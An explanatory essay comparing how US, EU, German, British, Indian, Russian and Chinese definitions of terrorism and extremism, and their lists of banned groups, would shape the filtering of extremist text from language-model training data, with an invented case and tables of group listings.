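# Whose legal definition of extremism should govern the filtering of AI training data

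## How training data is filtered, and where a definition of extremism enters

A large language model learns to produce text from a very large collection of existing text, most of it copied from the public web. Before training, the companies and institutes that build these models remove duplicates, spam, pornography and private data from the collection, and some also remove text they consider dangerous. Extremist and terrorist writing is an obvious candidate for removal, but a developer has to define it first. Governments have written many conflicting definitions, and people in most countries use the same few models.

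Extremist text is a tiny share of training data but still amounts to many documents. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, searched for it in Dolma, an open collection of about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text used to train the OLMo family of models. From a random sample of 200,000 documents, they estimated that about one in 2,000 contained extremist narratives or hate speech. Dolma holds roughly five billion documents besides computer code, so even if they overcounted tenfold, it contains hundreds of thousands of such documents.

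### Terrorism, extremism, hate speech and dissent

Terrorism usually means violence, or the threat of it, in pursuit of a political, religious or ideological aim. Extremism is a wider and vaguer label for positions outside what a society tolerates, which a person can hold without ever hurting anyone. In *AI Extremism*, Baele and Brace (2024) follow the researcher J. M. Berger in treating extremism as a worldview built on rigid, hostile identities of in-group and out-group. They also concede that nobody can draw a precise line between extremist communities and the mainstream.

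Hate speech expresses hatred of people for their religion, race, sexuality or a similar trait. It often appears in extremist writing but doesn't require a political programme. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, closely read thirty suspect texts and found that six were hate speech with no extremist narrative. Dissent is opposition to a government or its policies, and it includes peaceful support for an aim that a violent group happens to share. Dissent is what a loose definition of extremism is most likely to include by mistake.

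### Pretraining, post-training and output controls

Developers can act against unwanted text at three points. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model is trained to predict the next token in text containing trillions of tokens, and it picks up grammar, facts, arguments and styles in the process. Some developers end pretraining with an "annealing" phase that uses more carefully chosen material.

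Post-training comes next and uses far less data. The developer uses worked examples, human ratings or written principles to shape how the model answers and what it refuses. Output controls operate while people are using the finished model. They are separate programs that check a request or a reply and block some of them. Anthropic's report under the EU's Digital Services Act lists both kinds of measures for its Claude models: human feedback and a "constitution" of principles in training, and classifiers that check users' prompts.

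The question of whose definition should govern arises at all three points, but it is hardest in pretraining. A company can set its output controls differently for users in Germany and the United States, and can change either setting quickly. A pretraining filter is applied once, before the model exists, and the result affects every user. A single project often separates pretraining filtering from later safety work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the developers filtered sexual content and personal data out of the pretraining text, left most other safety work to post-training, and planned to add filters for individual harms later.

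### How a filter works

Filtering begins with the choice of sources. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveys 55 technical reports on language models and sorts their filtering methods into eight kinds, several of which amount to picking good sources and ignoring the rest. BERT, an early model, was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, with no further filtering. OpenWebText was built from pages that Reddit users had linked to, provided the link had at least three upvotes. Either approach will collect few militant communiqués, whatever their legal status. Current developers usually start from Common Crawl, a broader public archive of web pages, so they have more to remove.

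Blocklists of sites come next because they take little computation. The pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) checks each document's web domain against UT1, a public list that sorts sites into categories, and rejects a match in any category before any program has examined the text. It also checks web addresses for suspicious strings of letters, requiring one match for some strings and two for weaker ones. The UT1 step removed 12,057 documents, which held about 16.8 million tokens, or 0.26 per cent of the total. This is consistent with *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), which observes that most pretraining relies on simple filters that remove only a little harmful content.

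Site lists are particularly weak at filtering extremist writing because it can be scattered across many sites. The hateful and extremist texts that Nikolaev and Mattheis confirmed each came from a different domain. Most of the plainly extremist sites had contributed a single document to the sample, and many of the texts were comments on message boards and general information sites.

Word lists and classifiers work on the text itself. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of how the two fit together, though it deals with filtering out knowledge useful for biological weapons, not political content. The researchers used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. They kept any training document that contained fewer than two of those terms, which was about 92 per cent of the training set. The rest could go to a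 classifier, a smaller model they had trained on 198,184 documents labelled as dangerous, by their standard, or harmless. The classifier scored each document it received, and the researchers removed those that scored above a chosen threshold.

The word list alone would have removed 9.36 per cent of documents in the annealing data. Adding the classifier as a second check reduced this to 4.96 per cent, because it rated nearly half of the documents the list had caught as harmless. O'Brien and colleagues still chose to err towards removing too much, since they considered it worse to miss a harmful document than to lose a harmless one.

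A developer makes that trade by setting the classifier's threshold. Because extremist text is rare, even an accurate classifier can remove far more harmless documents than extremist ones. At the estimated rate of one document in 2,000, a sample of 200,000 contains 100 extremist documents. A classifier that finds all 100 and wrongly flags just 1 per cent of the rest also removes about 2,000 harmless documents, or twenty for each extremist one. Raising the threshold removes fewer harmless documents but misses some extremist ones. Adding more classifiers has the opposite effect if a flag from any one of them is enough to remove a document. *MONET* (2026), a collection of images, adopted that rule for sexual content and accepted some wrongful removals.

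People usually check samples at the end of the process. For *MONET*, reviewers looked through the 100 images most similar to a small set of known bad ones and found nothing further to remove. Mattheis, by contrast, read her thirty texts three times, on different days. Nobody can read billions of documents, so in practice the definition the programs apply determines what is removed.

### Three forms a legal definition can take

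The simplest form of definition is a list of names. Many governments designate, or proscribe, terrorist groups by formally putting them on a published list. A developer can use such a list to block the groups' websites or any text that contains their names. Government lists are already used in filtering, though for another purpose. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company uses the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets as a signal when deciding which websites to exclude. The resulting model, filtered partly with this American list, is sold in Europe.

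A definition can also enter less visibly, through labelled examples. People mark a few thousand documents as extremist or not, and a classifier learns to reproduce the pattern. If they follow a statute, the filter reflects their understanding of it, but the statute isn't stated anywhere in the code. They may also follow some other standard. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, one of the most openly documented models. Under "removal of illegal content", it describes a multilingual classifier for toxic language. Toxicity is about tone and insult, so such a classifier might pass a politely worded call to arms and remove a furious but lawful complaint.

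The newest method gives a language model a written definition and has it judge each document against it. Nikolaev and Mattheis did this with three definitions, one from the British government and two from scholars. The British definition covers the promotion of an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy the rights of others, to overturn liberal democracy, or to make it easier for others to do so. Their instructions to the model ended with "Use only the content of the document. Ignore source or author." The model had to answer yes or no. Anyone can read and dispute a written definition, which is an advantage over a set of labels. However, running a capable model over every document in a collection of trillions of tokens is expensive, and Nikolaev and Mattheis used only a sample.

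The largest developers have not disclosed which of these forms, if any, they use for extremist text. The EU's AI Act requires them to publish summaries of their training data, and the European Commission's template, in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), has a section on illegal material that mentions terrorist content. The developers' answers are brief. OpenAI refers to keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known ones. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) has one sentence, on "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) mentions pornography, violence and child sexual abuse material. None of the three companies cites a terrorist list or defines extremism. AIAL's *GPAI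 Training Transparency*, a tracker of these summaries, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to lack one.

### Four documents and one banned group

An invented case shows how much depends on the form. The Harbour Front wants independence for a coastal region and has planted bombs to get it. The national government has banned it. Four documents that mention the Front by name turn up in a crawl of the web:

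- a communiqué on the Front's own website, which claims a bombing and urges supporters to carry out more;
- a newspaper report that quotes two sentences of the communiqué;
- a full copy of the communiqué in a historian's online archive, under a short catalogue note;
- an essay by a teacher who shares the Front's aim, rejects its violence and wants the ban lifted.

| Document | Blocklist of the group's sites | Blocklist of the group's name | Classifier trained on labelled examples | Written definition: "incites violence", judged on the text alone |
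|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communiqué | Removes | Removes | Removes | Removes |
| News report | Keeps | Removes | Depends on the threshold | Should keep, may err |
| Archive copy | Keeps | Removes | Removes | Removes |
| Supporter's essay | Keeps | Removes | Keeps, unless the labels count sympathy as extremism | Keeps |

The site blocklist works well here only because the case is simple. It would miss the communiqué if a sympathiser reposted it on an ordinary message board. The name blocklist removes everything, including the reporting a reader would need to learn what the Front did. A less strict version that also required a second term, such as the Front leader's name, would probably still remove all four.

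Suppose the classifier scores the communiqué 0.96, the archive copy 0.93, the news report 0.60 and the essay 0.20. A threshold of 0.8 removes the first two, and a threshold of 0.5 also removes the news report. The essay scores low because its language is peaceful. If the people labelling the examples had worked from a law that forbids support for a banned group, they would have marked essays like it as extremist, and it would have scored higher. Similarly, a filter that uses a written definition would remove the teacher's essay if the definition changed from "incites violence" to "incites violence or supports a proscribed organisation". News reports are known to be difficult to classify, even for judges with a definition in front of them. Of the thirty texts that Mattheis read, four were news articles that two language models, one after the other, had classed as extremist.

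An archive's copy of a communiqué is hard to filter correctly because it has the same words as the original and differs only in who published it and why. A judge instructed to ignore the source cannot remove the original and keep the archive copy. The developer could give the judge the source, but would then have to decide which archives are genuine.

Suppose a neighboring country has never banned the Front. A name blocklist built from that country's list keeps all four documents, including the call for more bombings. The written definition of incitement gives the same result in both countries if both accept it, but many pairs of countries would not.

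A model trained on either selection goes to users in both countries, and those who dislike the result have little recourse. They can paste a missing document into a prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models do use information supplied that way, but this helps only someone who already has the document. Restoring the material to the model itself takes further training, which *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) estimates is reasonably efficient for the developer but still quite expensive for an outsider trying to get round the filter. Both findings come from work on dangerous capabilities and may not hold for political text. Even so, the power to reverse a removal lies with the company, not with citizens, whether or not the company followed their country's law.

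## How national laws and terrorist lists disagree

UN member states have repeatedly tried and failed to agree on a definition of terrorism, largely because they disagree about movements that claim to fight for national liberation. In *Terrorist Definitions and Designations Lists*, a 2019 guide for technology companies, Meserole and Byman found some agreement among liberal democracies that terrorists are non-state actors who use or threaten violence against noncombatants, want to frighten a wider audience, and have a political or similar cause. Governments have since listed groups that lack one or more of these features.

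A country's list of banned groups is also separate from its law on speech. The United States lists many groups but has very weak restrictions on what people may write about them. Britain makes it a crime to express some kinds of support for a group on its list. A developer who wants to follow "the law" on extremism therefore has to choose both a country and which of its laws to follow.

### The United States

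The Secretary of State keeps the main American terrorist list, the list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) List* (2025), the secretary may add a group if it is foreign, engages in terrorism or retains the capability and intent to do so, and threatens American nationals or the country's defence, foreign relations or economic interests. Because of the last condition, a violent group that threatens only its own government may not be on the list.

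The statute relies on two definitions. One, from foreign relations law, requires "politically motivated violence" against noncombatants. The other, from immigration law, names violent acts such as hijacking and assassination, with little regard to motive, so a drug cartel fits it far more easily. In September 2025 the list had 81 entries, including twelve Latin American and Caribbean criminal groups that the Trump administration had added that year. By 13 November 2026 the administration had designated 22 such groups, according to Verza's *Trump list of US-designated 'foreign terrorist organizations' in Latin America* for the Associated Press. Anyone who used the list to identify extremist ideology would block the Sinaloa cartel as well as al-Qaida.

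Once a group is on the list, anyone under American jurisdiction who knowingly gives it "material support or resources" commits a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, or up to life if someone dies as a result. Support includes money, weapons, training, services and expert advice. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), American activists wanted to teach the PKK, a Kurdish militant movement, to use international law and petition the United Nations. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress could make this a crime because such help might free the group's resources for violence or lend it legitimacy. The ruling applies to support coordinated with the group, so people who praise the PKK without working for it or under its direction commit no offence.

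That freedom goes back to *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked of revenge at a filmed rally. The state may punish someone for advocating violence only if the words are directed to producing imminent lawless action and are likely to produce it. A manifesto that calls for bombings at no particular time usually doesn't meet those conditions, so most of the extremist writing on the web is legal to publish in the United States.

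A second American list, of Specially Designated Global Terrorists, carries financial sanctions. The government blocks a listed group's assets and generally forbids Americans to deal with it, but the offence at issue in *Holder* doesn't apply. The Taliban are on this list but not the first. The Lead Inspector General's *Operation Enduring Sentinel and Other U.S. Government Activities Related to Afghanistan* (2026), a report to Congress, confirmed their status for the quarter ending 30 June 2026. An earlier briefing by the Lead Inspector General (2026) noted that the State Department was considering adding them to the first, more severe list as well.

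US federal law defines domestic terrorism but doesn't make it a separate offence or provide for a list of domestic groups. In September 2025 President Trump signed an order calling antifa, a loose left-wing movement, a domestic terrorist organisation, but the order couldn't extend the material support offence to it. The government has more power over foreign groups. On 26 August 2026 the State Department designated three based in Europe, two of which advocate Palestinian rights, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *State Department advances Trump crackdown on ‘far-left terrorism’* (2026). The Base, a neo-Nazi network founded by an American, is on the British and EU lists but was not among the 81 foreign organisations on the State Department's list in September 2025.

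### The European Union

The EU has a criminal law directive, a regulation on online content and a sanctions list, each with a different purpose. The 2017 directive on combating terrorism requires almost all member states to punish "public provocation" to commit a terrorist offence. A person commits public provocation by intentionally spreading a message that directly or indirectly advocates terrorist offences and so creates a danger that someone will commit one. Glorifying a past attack can count as indirect advocacy, but it must still create such a danger. Unlike in American law, the danger need not be imminent.

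The 2021 regulation on terrorist content online uses similar wording to define terrorist content as material that incites or threatens terrorist offences, asks people to commit them or join in a terrorist group's activities, or teaches people how to make weapons or use other methods for an attack. National authorities can order a hosting service to remove such content within an hour. The regulation exempts material published for education, journalism, art, research or counterterrorism, and it protects controversial views in public debate. The historian's copy of the Harbour Front's communiqué should qualify for the research exemption even though its text is identical to the version on the Front's own site.

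The regulation's definition is based on conduct, but it uses a list of named groups as supporting evidence. Under a recital in the explanatory preamble, authorities should treat it as an important factor if the material comes from a group on the EU's sanctions list.

The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2026/455* (2026) set out the EU terrorist list on 26 February, with only 13 people and 23 groups. The Council maintained the list on 30 July, according to *Terrorism Regime* (2026), by Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board. To count as a terrorist act, conduct must be a serious offence under national law and aim to intimidate a population, compel a government or international organisation to do something, or destabilise a country's basic structures. The offences range from killing and hostage-taking to cutting off water supplies and interfering with computer systems.

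A group can be put on the list only after a court or similar authority has opened an investigation or prosecution on serious evidence, or convicted someone. All the member governments must then agree, so any one of them can keep a group off. The Council reviews the names at least every six months. A listing freezes the group's assets and forbids anyone to fund it, but doesn't ban membership or praise. The February text did widen the Council's powers over leading members, and its preamble mentions representatives who "encourage, defend or justify" terrorist acts.

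The 23 groups on the EU terrorist list do not include Al-Qaida or Islamic State. Both fall under the sanctions regime that carries out UN decisions, and the Council of the EU's *EU Terrorist List* (2026) describes the list as separate from that regime. A developer who blocked only the names on the list would leave the best-known jihadist groups in the training data.

### Germany

German law goes well beyond what the EU requires. The constitution prohibits associations whose aims or activities break the criminal law or are directed against the constitutional order or understanding between nations. The federal interior minister issues the ban, or a state's minister does if the group operates only in that state, and the group can challenge it in the administrative courts. The federal ministry banned the PKK's activities in 1993, Hezbollah's in 2020 and Hamas's in 2023. Only the Federal Constitutional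 Court can ban a political party.

A ban restricts speech. Section 86 of the Criminal Code punishes people who distribute propaganda for banned organisations and, since 2021, for groups on the EU's terrorist list. Section 86a punishes the public use of banned groups' symbols, including flags, salutes and slogans. Both sections apply even if nobody incites violence, but they have exceptions for art, research, teaching and reporting. Section 130 applies even when no banned group is involved. It covers incitement to hatred against parts of the population, Holocaust denial, and glorification of Nazi rule that disturbs the public peace in a way that violates the victims' dignity.

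Of all banned symbols, slogans matter most for text data, and German law on them is unsettled. The German interior ministry's 2023 order against Hamas named "From the river to the sea" as one of the group's symbols. Many people with no link to Hamas also use the phrase, and German courts have since disagreed about whether using it is an offence.

Germany's domestic intelligence service, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, classifies organisations as "extremist" when it believes they are working against the free democratic order. The classification makes it easier for the service to monitor them, but it doesn't ban them or make their writings illegal. In May 2025 the service classified the Alternative for Germany as confirmed right-wing extremist, then suspended the label while a court considered the party's challenge. A filter that treated "extremist" as a synonym for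 "illegal" would have removed the manifesto of a party that was still legal and had won about a fifth of the vote in that year's federal election.

### The United Kingdom

Britain ties its speech offences directly to its list of proscribed groups. Under the government's guidance, *Proscribed terrorist groups or organisations* (2025), the Home Secretary may proscribe a group that commits, prepares for, promotes or encourages terrorism, if a ban is proportionate. Terrorism here includes serious damage to property and serious disruption of an electronic system, even if nobody is hurt, provided the aim is to influence a government or intimidate the public for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

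It is then a crime to invite support for the group, even if that support is only moral approval, or to express an opinion that favours the group while being reckless about whether this will encourage others to support it. Both offences carry a maximum sentence of 14 years. Publishing a picture of the group's flag in circumstances that suggest membership or support can lead to six months in prison. The offences apply whatever name the group is using, but not to groups that are only subject to an asset freeze.

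The "promotes or encourages" wording can cover a group that denies using violence, such as Hizb ut-Tahrir, an Islamist movement that calls for a caliphate. Britain proscribed it in January 2024, but it was not on the State Department's list in September 2025.

The ban on Palestine Action tested the property clause. The group had broken into arms factories and damaged military aircraft, and the Home Secretary proscribed it in July 2025. The High Court quashed the ban in February 2026 but left it in force pending an appeal. On 15 June the Court of Appeal (2026) reversed the High Court's decision, and the claimant said she would seek permission to appeal to the Supreme Court.

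The British definition of extremism, which Nikolaev and Mattheis gave to their language model, is government policy rather than statute. The government published it in March 2024 to help departments decide which groups to meet or fund. It creates no offence, and a group that fits it can be entirely legal.

### India

Under India's Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act of 1967, the central government can ban a group by adding it to the Act's schedule of terrorist organisations or by declaring it an "unlawful association". A tribunal headed by a High Court judge must confirm such a declaration within six months.

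The second kind of ban covers unlawful activity, which need not be violent. It includes words, signs or images that support a claim for any part of India to secede. It also includes questioning the country's sovereignty and territorial integrity, or causing "disaffection" against India. People who take part in or advocate such activity face up to seven years in prison. In 2023 the Supreme Court overturned its more lenient 2011 rulings and held that membership of an unlawful association is enough for a conviction, even if the member has done nothing violent.

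Indian courts have sometimes applied speech law more narrowly than its wording suggests. In *Balwant Singh v. State of Punjab* (1995), the Supreme Court acquitted two men who had shouted slogans for Khalistan, an independent Sikh state, outside a cinema on the day of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's assassination. The slogans had caused no disorder. But the men were charged with sedition and promoting enmity, not under the 1967 Act, so the case offers limited protection to someone the government accuses of supporting secession today.

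India's government can also block a text without acting against its author. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets it order internet companies to block public access to material on grounds that include India's sovereignty, security, public order and friendly relations with other countries. The Supreme Court upheld this power in 2015. The accompanying rules keep requests and complaints confidential, so outsiders can't compile a complete list of what has been blocked.

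### Russia and China

Russia's 2002 law on extremist activity covers violent attempts to change the constitutional order and incitement of social, racial, national or religious discord, whether or not it calls for violence. Courts ban organisations and individual texts, and the Justice Ministry publishes a list of more than 5,000 banned materials. In 2017 the Supreme Court banned the Jehovah's Witnesses, a pacifist denomination, as extremist. The Criminal Code separately punishes public justification of terrorism and public calls for separatism.

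China's counterterrorism law, in force since 2016, defines terrorism to include "propositions" as well as acts. Meserole and Byman regard such references to thought or speech as typical of authoritarian states. A state counterterrorism body designates groups and also makes the final decision if a group asks for a review. Chinese criminal law punishes incitement to split the country and, in serious cases, possession of material that advocates terrorism or extremism. Since 2017, the regulations for Xinjiang, the mainly Muslim region in the north-west, have treated "abnormal" beards and the rejection of state television as signs of extremism.

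### Four tests

| | Must speech incite or threaten violence? | Is praise or a symbol enough? | Does peaceful separatism count? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, unless the speaker is working with a listed group | No | No | Secretary of State lists groups; courts can review |
| EU | Mostly; instruction and recruitment also count | Only praise that creates a danger of an attack | No | Council lists groups unanimously; national authorities judge content |
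| Germany | No | Yes, with exceptions for art, research, teaching and news | Not a crime, but can justify surveillance | Interior ministers ban associations; Constitutional Court bans parties |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes, in many circumstances, for a proscribed group | No | Home Secretary, with Parliament's approval; courts can review |
| India | No | Yes, if it supports secession; otherwise depends on intent | Yes | Central government; a tribunal reviews bans on unlawful associations |
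| Russia | No | Yes | Yes | Courts, usually at prosecutors' request |
| China | No | Yes | Yes | State counterterrorism body; courts in criminal trials |

These countries would treat the teacher's peaceful essay from the Harbour Front case differently. An American teacher could publish it freely, as long as the Front had no part in it. Nothing in it would count as terrorist content under EU law. In Britain the argument for independence would be legal, but the teacher could be prosecuted for a passage that a court understood as support for the Front itself. Anyone affected by a British ban has a right to ask the Home Secretary to lift it. In India, Russia or China, the call for independence could be enough for a prosecution if it concerned that country's own coast.

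That condition makes laws on separatism hard to apply in other countries. India's Act protects only India's territory. A developer following it in a model for worldwide use would have to remove arguments for Khalistan and keep arguments for Catalan independence, or else extend the rule to every country's borders, though no Indian legislature has asked for that.

Definitions based on incitement work better across borders, because a call to plant a bomb is recognisable in any country. But the American and European versions differ over how immediate the danger must be, so a general call to attack unbelievers could be lawful in Ohio and a crime in France.

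### Eight groups

The table below compares formal listings. The date in a column heading applies to every cell below it without its own date. "FTO" means the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations, and "SDGT" means the American sanctions list. The UN column covers the Security Council's sanctions on al-Qaida, Islamic State and the Taliban, because the UN keeps no general list of terrorist groups.

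| Group | United States (September 2025) | EU common list (February 2026) | United Kingdom (January 2026) | UN (November 2025) | A decision elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamas | FTO | Listed | Proscribed in full | Not listed | Germany banned its activities, November 2023 |
| Hezbollah | FTO | Military wing only | Proscribed in full | Not listed | Germany banned all its activities, April 2020 |
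| PKK | FTO | Listed | Proscribed | Not listed | Germany banned its activities, November 1993 |
| Taliban | SDGT, not FTO (June 2026) | Not on this list | Not proscribed | Leaders and associates listed | Russia suspended its ban, April 2025 |
| Hayat Tahrir al-Sham | Off the FTO list (July 2025) and the SDGT list (August 2026) | Not on this list | Removed, October 2025 | Listed | Canada removed it, December 2025 |
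| Revolutionary Guards | FTO | Listed | Designated as a state threat, not as terrorist (July 2026) | Not listed as terrorist | Canada listed them, June 2024 |
| Muslim Brotherhood | Lebanese branch FTO and SDGT; Egyptian and Jordanian branches SDGT (January 2026) | Not listed | Not proscribed | Not listed | Egypt declared it terrorist, December 2013 |
| Sikhs for Justice | Not an FTO | Not listed | Not proscribed | Not listed | India banned it as an unlawful association, July 2019, renewed July 2024 |

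Only two of these eight groups, Hamas and the PKK, appear in full on the American, British and EU terrorist lists. The EU lists only the military wing of Hezbollah, the Lebanese party and militia, while the United States, Britain and Germany make no such distinction. A filter that followed the EU list would have to distinguish statements by Hezbollah's fighters from statements by its members of parliament, even though both appear under the same name.

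Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, a Syrian Islamist group that grew out of an al-Qaida affiliate, led the overthrow of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024, and its leader became president. The State Department revoked the group's listing as a Foreign Terrorist Organization in July 2025 but kept it on the sanctions list. *Removal of Syria's designation as a State Sponsor of Terrorism* (2026), a notice from the US Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC), records that the sanctions listing ended on 24 August 2026. Britain had listed the group only as an alias of al-Qaida, and the government's change log, *Proscribed terrorist groups or organisations* (2013), shows that it dropped the alias. A developer who filtered by the American lists in June 2025 would have removed the statements of a sitting government, and a model trained on the filtered data would still have lacked them after the lists changed.

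The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, is hard to fit into a law written for groups that aren't states. The United States listed it anyway in 2019. Meserole and Byman noted that critics saw this as political and warned that other countries could do the same to parts of the American military. The EU followed in February 2026. Britain passed a separate statute for bodies linked to foreign states and used it on 17 July against the Guards and two other organisations (*First groups designated as threat to national security*, 2026).

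Under that statute, the Home Secretary must reasonably believe that a body is involved in "foreign power threat activity" and that designation is necessary to protect the safety or interests of the UK, according to the law firm Freshfields. This test has nothing to do with terrorism, but the result for a writer is much the same as under a terrorist listing. Expressing support for the Guards can bring up to 14 years in prison, according to The Algemeiner's *British Government to Designate Iran’s IRGC a National Security Threat*. A developer who used only Britain's terrorist list would miss an organisation that British law treats almost identically to those on it.

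The Muslim Brotherhood is a difficult case because one name covers many organisations. It began in Egypt in 1928 and now has branches and affiliated parties in much of the Arab world. In January 2026 the US government designated three of them, which Rubio (2026), in *Terrorist Designations Of Muslim Brotherhood Chapters*, called a first step. Only the Lebanese branch received the FTO label, which AP's *Trump labels 3 Muslim Brotherhood branches as terrorist organizations* (2026) described as the most severe. A blocklist containing the words "Muslim Brotherhood" would ignore these distinctions. It would also filter out text about branches the US did not designate in January, along with almost any history of modern Egypt.

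Lists also differ when one government removes a group and another does not. The United States removed the Abu Nidal Organisation, a Palestinian militant group, from its FTO list in 2017 and the Egyptian group Gama'a al-Islamiyya in 2022. Both were still on the EU's list in February 2026. Britain removed the International Sikh Youth Federation from its list in 2016, but India kept the group on its own.

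Sikhs for Justice, based in New York, campaigns for Khalistan and organises unofficial referendums among Sikhs abroad. India has banned it, and in 2020 designated its co-founder, Gurpatwant Singh Pannun, as an individual terrorist. None of the other lists in the table includes the organisation. Babbar Khalsa and the Khalistan Zindabad Force, violent groups with the same goal, are on both the EU's and India's lists. The EU and India therefore agree about these violent groups but disagree about whether to treat a campaign for a vote the same way. Filtering by the Indian standard would remove the campaign's own arguments from the training data of a model also used by Sikhs in Canada or Britain, who can lawfully make those arguments.

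## What these laws require of training data

Most laws on terrorist and extremist text apply to people who publish it or host it for others, and a few apply to people who merely possess it. Hardly any mention training a model on it. China has a national standard that limits what developers may put into training data. The EU requires developers to describe how they exclude illegal material, but it doesn't require them to exclude it. Elsewhere, developers must work out whether offences aimed at propagandists or plotters could also cover a company that copies billions of web pages.

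### Publishing, hosting, possessing and training

Building and using a model involves several acts that the law treats differently. The developer first downloads and stores text, which is a form of possession. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Nobody outside the company sees the text at this point. Some developers also publish the text they collected, as happened with the Dolma dataset. Once people use the finished model, it may repeat passages it has memorised, which looks more like publishing.

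A text can be legal at one of these points and illegal at another. The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content, for example, covers services that store material at a user's request and make it available to the public. A private training set meets neither condition, so a national authority couldn't use the regulation to order material removed from it within one hour.

Possession offences restrict private collections the most, and some courts have been wary of them. The French parliament twice made it a crime to visit terrorist websites habitually, and the Constitutional Council struck down both versions in 2017. In 2020 the Council also ruled that courts could not punish people simply for keeping material that glorifies terrorism.

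### China's standard for training data

China has the most detailed rules on training data. *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is only recommended, so a company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it. However, regulations from 2023 require any service offered to the public that can shape opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The standard was written to support this filing and registration work, so a developer that wants to launch a chatbot in China has a strong reason to meet it.

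The standard's drafters include companies it governs, such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, as well as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. In its English edition of the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

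Developers must keep out "illegal and unhealthy" information, which the standard divides into 29 types of risk. Nine cover discrimination, five cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven cover individual rights such as privacy and reputation. The other eight come under the heading of content that violates "socialist core values":

- inciting subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system;
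- endangering national security or interests, or harming the national image;
- inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability;
- promoting terrorism or extremism;
- promoting ethnic hatred;
- promoting violence, obscenity or pornography;
- spreading false and harmful information;
- anything else that laws and administrative regulations prohibit.

The standard doesn't define terrorism or extremism, so a developer would have to look to Chinese criminal and counterterrorism law. But the exact definition matters less than it would elsewhere, because a developer could class a peaceful argument for Tibetan independence as separatist, extremist or harmful to the national image, and the page would count equally against its source whichever label the developer chose.

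A developer must check each source twice, before and after collecting data from it. A source can be a web domain, a data supplier or an existing dataset. For the first check, the developer examines a random sample by hand, with keywords or with a classifier. If more than 5 per cent of the sample contains any of the 29 types of risk, the developer must not collect from that source. After collection, the developer samples the collected data and applies the same limit. It must also filter all the remaining data before training.

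An appendix on preparing and testing the filters calls for a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each of the eight types of violation of socialist core values and at least 100 for each of the nine types of discrimination. Those minimums total only 2,500, so the developer decides how to allocate most of the list. The developer should update the library at least once a week, so a new protest slogan could enter the filter within days.

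After filtering, reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each kind of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must be clean. Automated tools check at least a tenth of all the data, and 98 per cent of that sample must pass.

These limits are loose if only terrorism and extremism count. Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that one document in 2,000, or 0.05 per cent, of English web text is extremist or hateful. The manual check allows 4 per cent of items to fail, which is eighty times that estimate, although the two figures rest on different definitions. Jihadist or neo-Nazi material would rarely cause an ordinary source to fail, but the broader political categories are much more likely to.

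### How 51 pages exclude a news site

Suppose a developer samples 1,000 of the 200,000 articles on a foreign news site. If the classifier flags 50 of them, which is exactly the 5 per cent limit, the developer may collect the site and remove the flagged articles individually. If it flags 51, the developer can't use the site at all.

Those 51 articles might consist of 6 reports that quote terrorist groups, 20 about demands for independence in Tibet or Xinjiang, and 25 about protests against the Communist Party. None would have to incite violence to be flagged. At that rate, the classifier would flag about 10,200 articles across the whole site, and the developer would also lose the 189,800 that weren't flagged.

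Near the limit, the outcome depends partly on chance. If the classifier would flag 4.5 per cent of the whole site, a random sample of 1,000 articles will contain 51 or more flagged ones about one time in five. A larger sample would reduce the error, but the standard sets no minimum size. A spot check by keyword also has the same weakness as the name blocklist in the Harbour Front case.

The data tests count only the material that a developer has failed to remove, and none limits how much harmless text the developer discards. The appendix does guard against finished models refusing too much. The developer should prepare at least 500 questions that the model must not refuse, covering subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups and history. But a model that answers all of them may still have learned about those subjects from a narrow selection of sources. The standard requires several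 sources for each language and, if the developer uses any foreign data, a "reasonable" mix of domestic and foreign data, with Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan counted as foreign.

A companion standard, GB/T 45652, covers data for pretraining and fine-tuning. Its draft, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2024), would require developers to record the source of every sample, check it for 29 types of risk and keep the results. They would then have to filter the risky samples "adequately", which leaves some discretion. China issued the final version in April 2025, but as of that November, CSET's translators had not seen a public copy of the full text.

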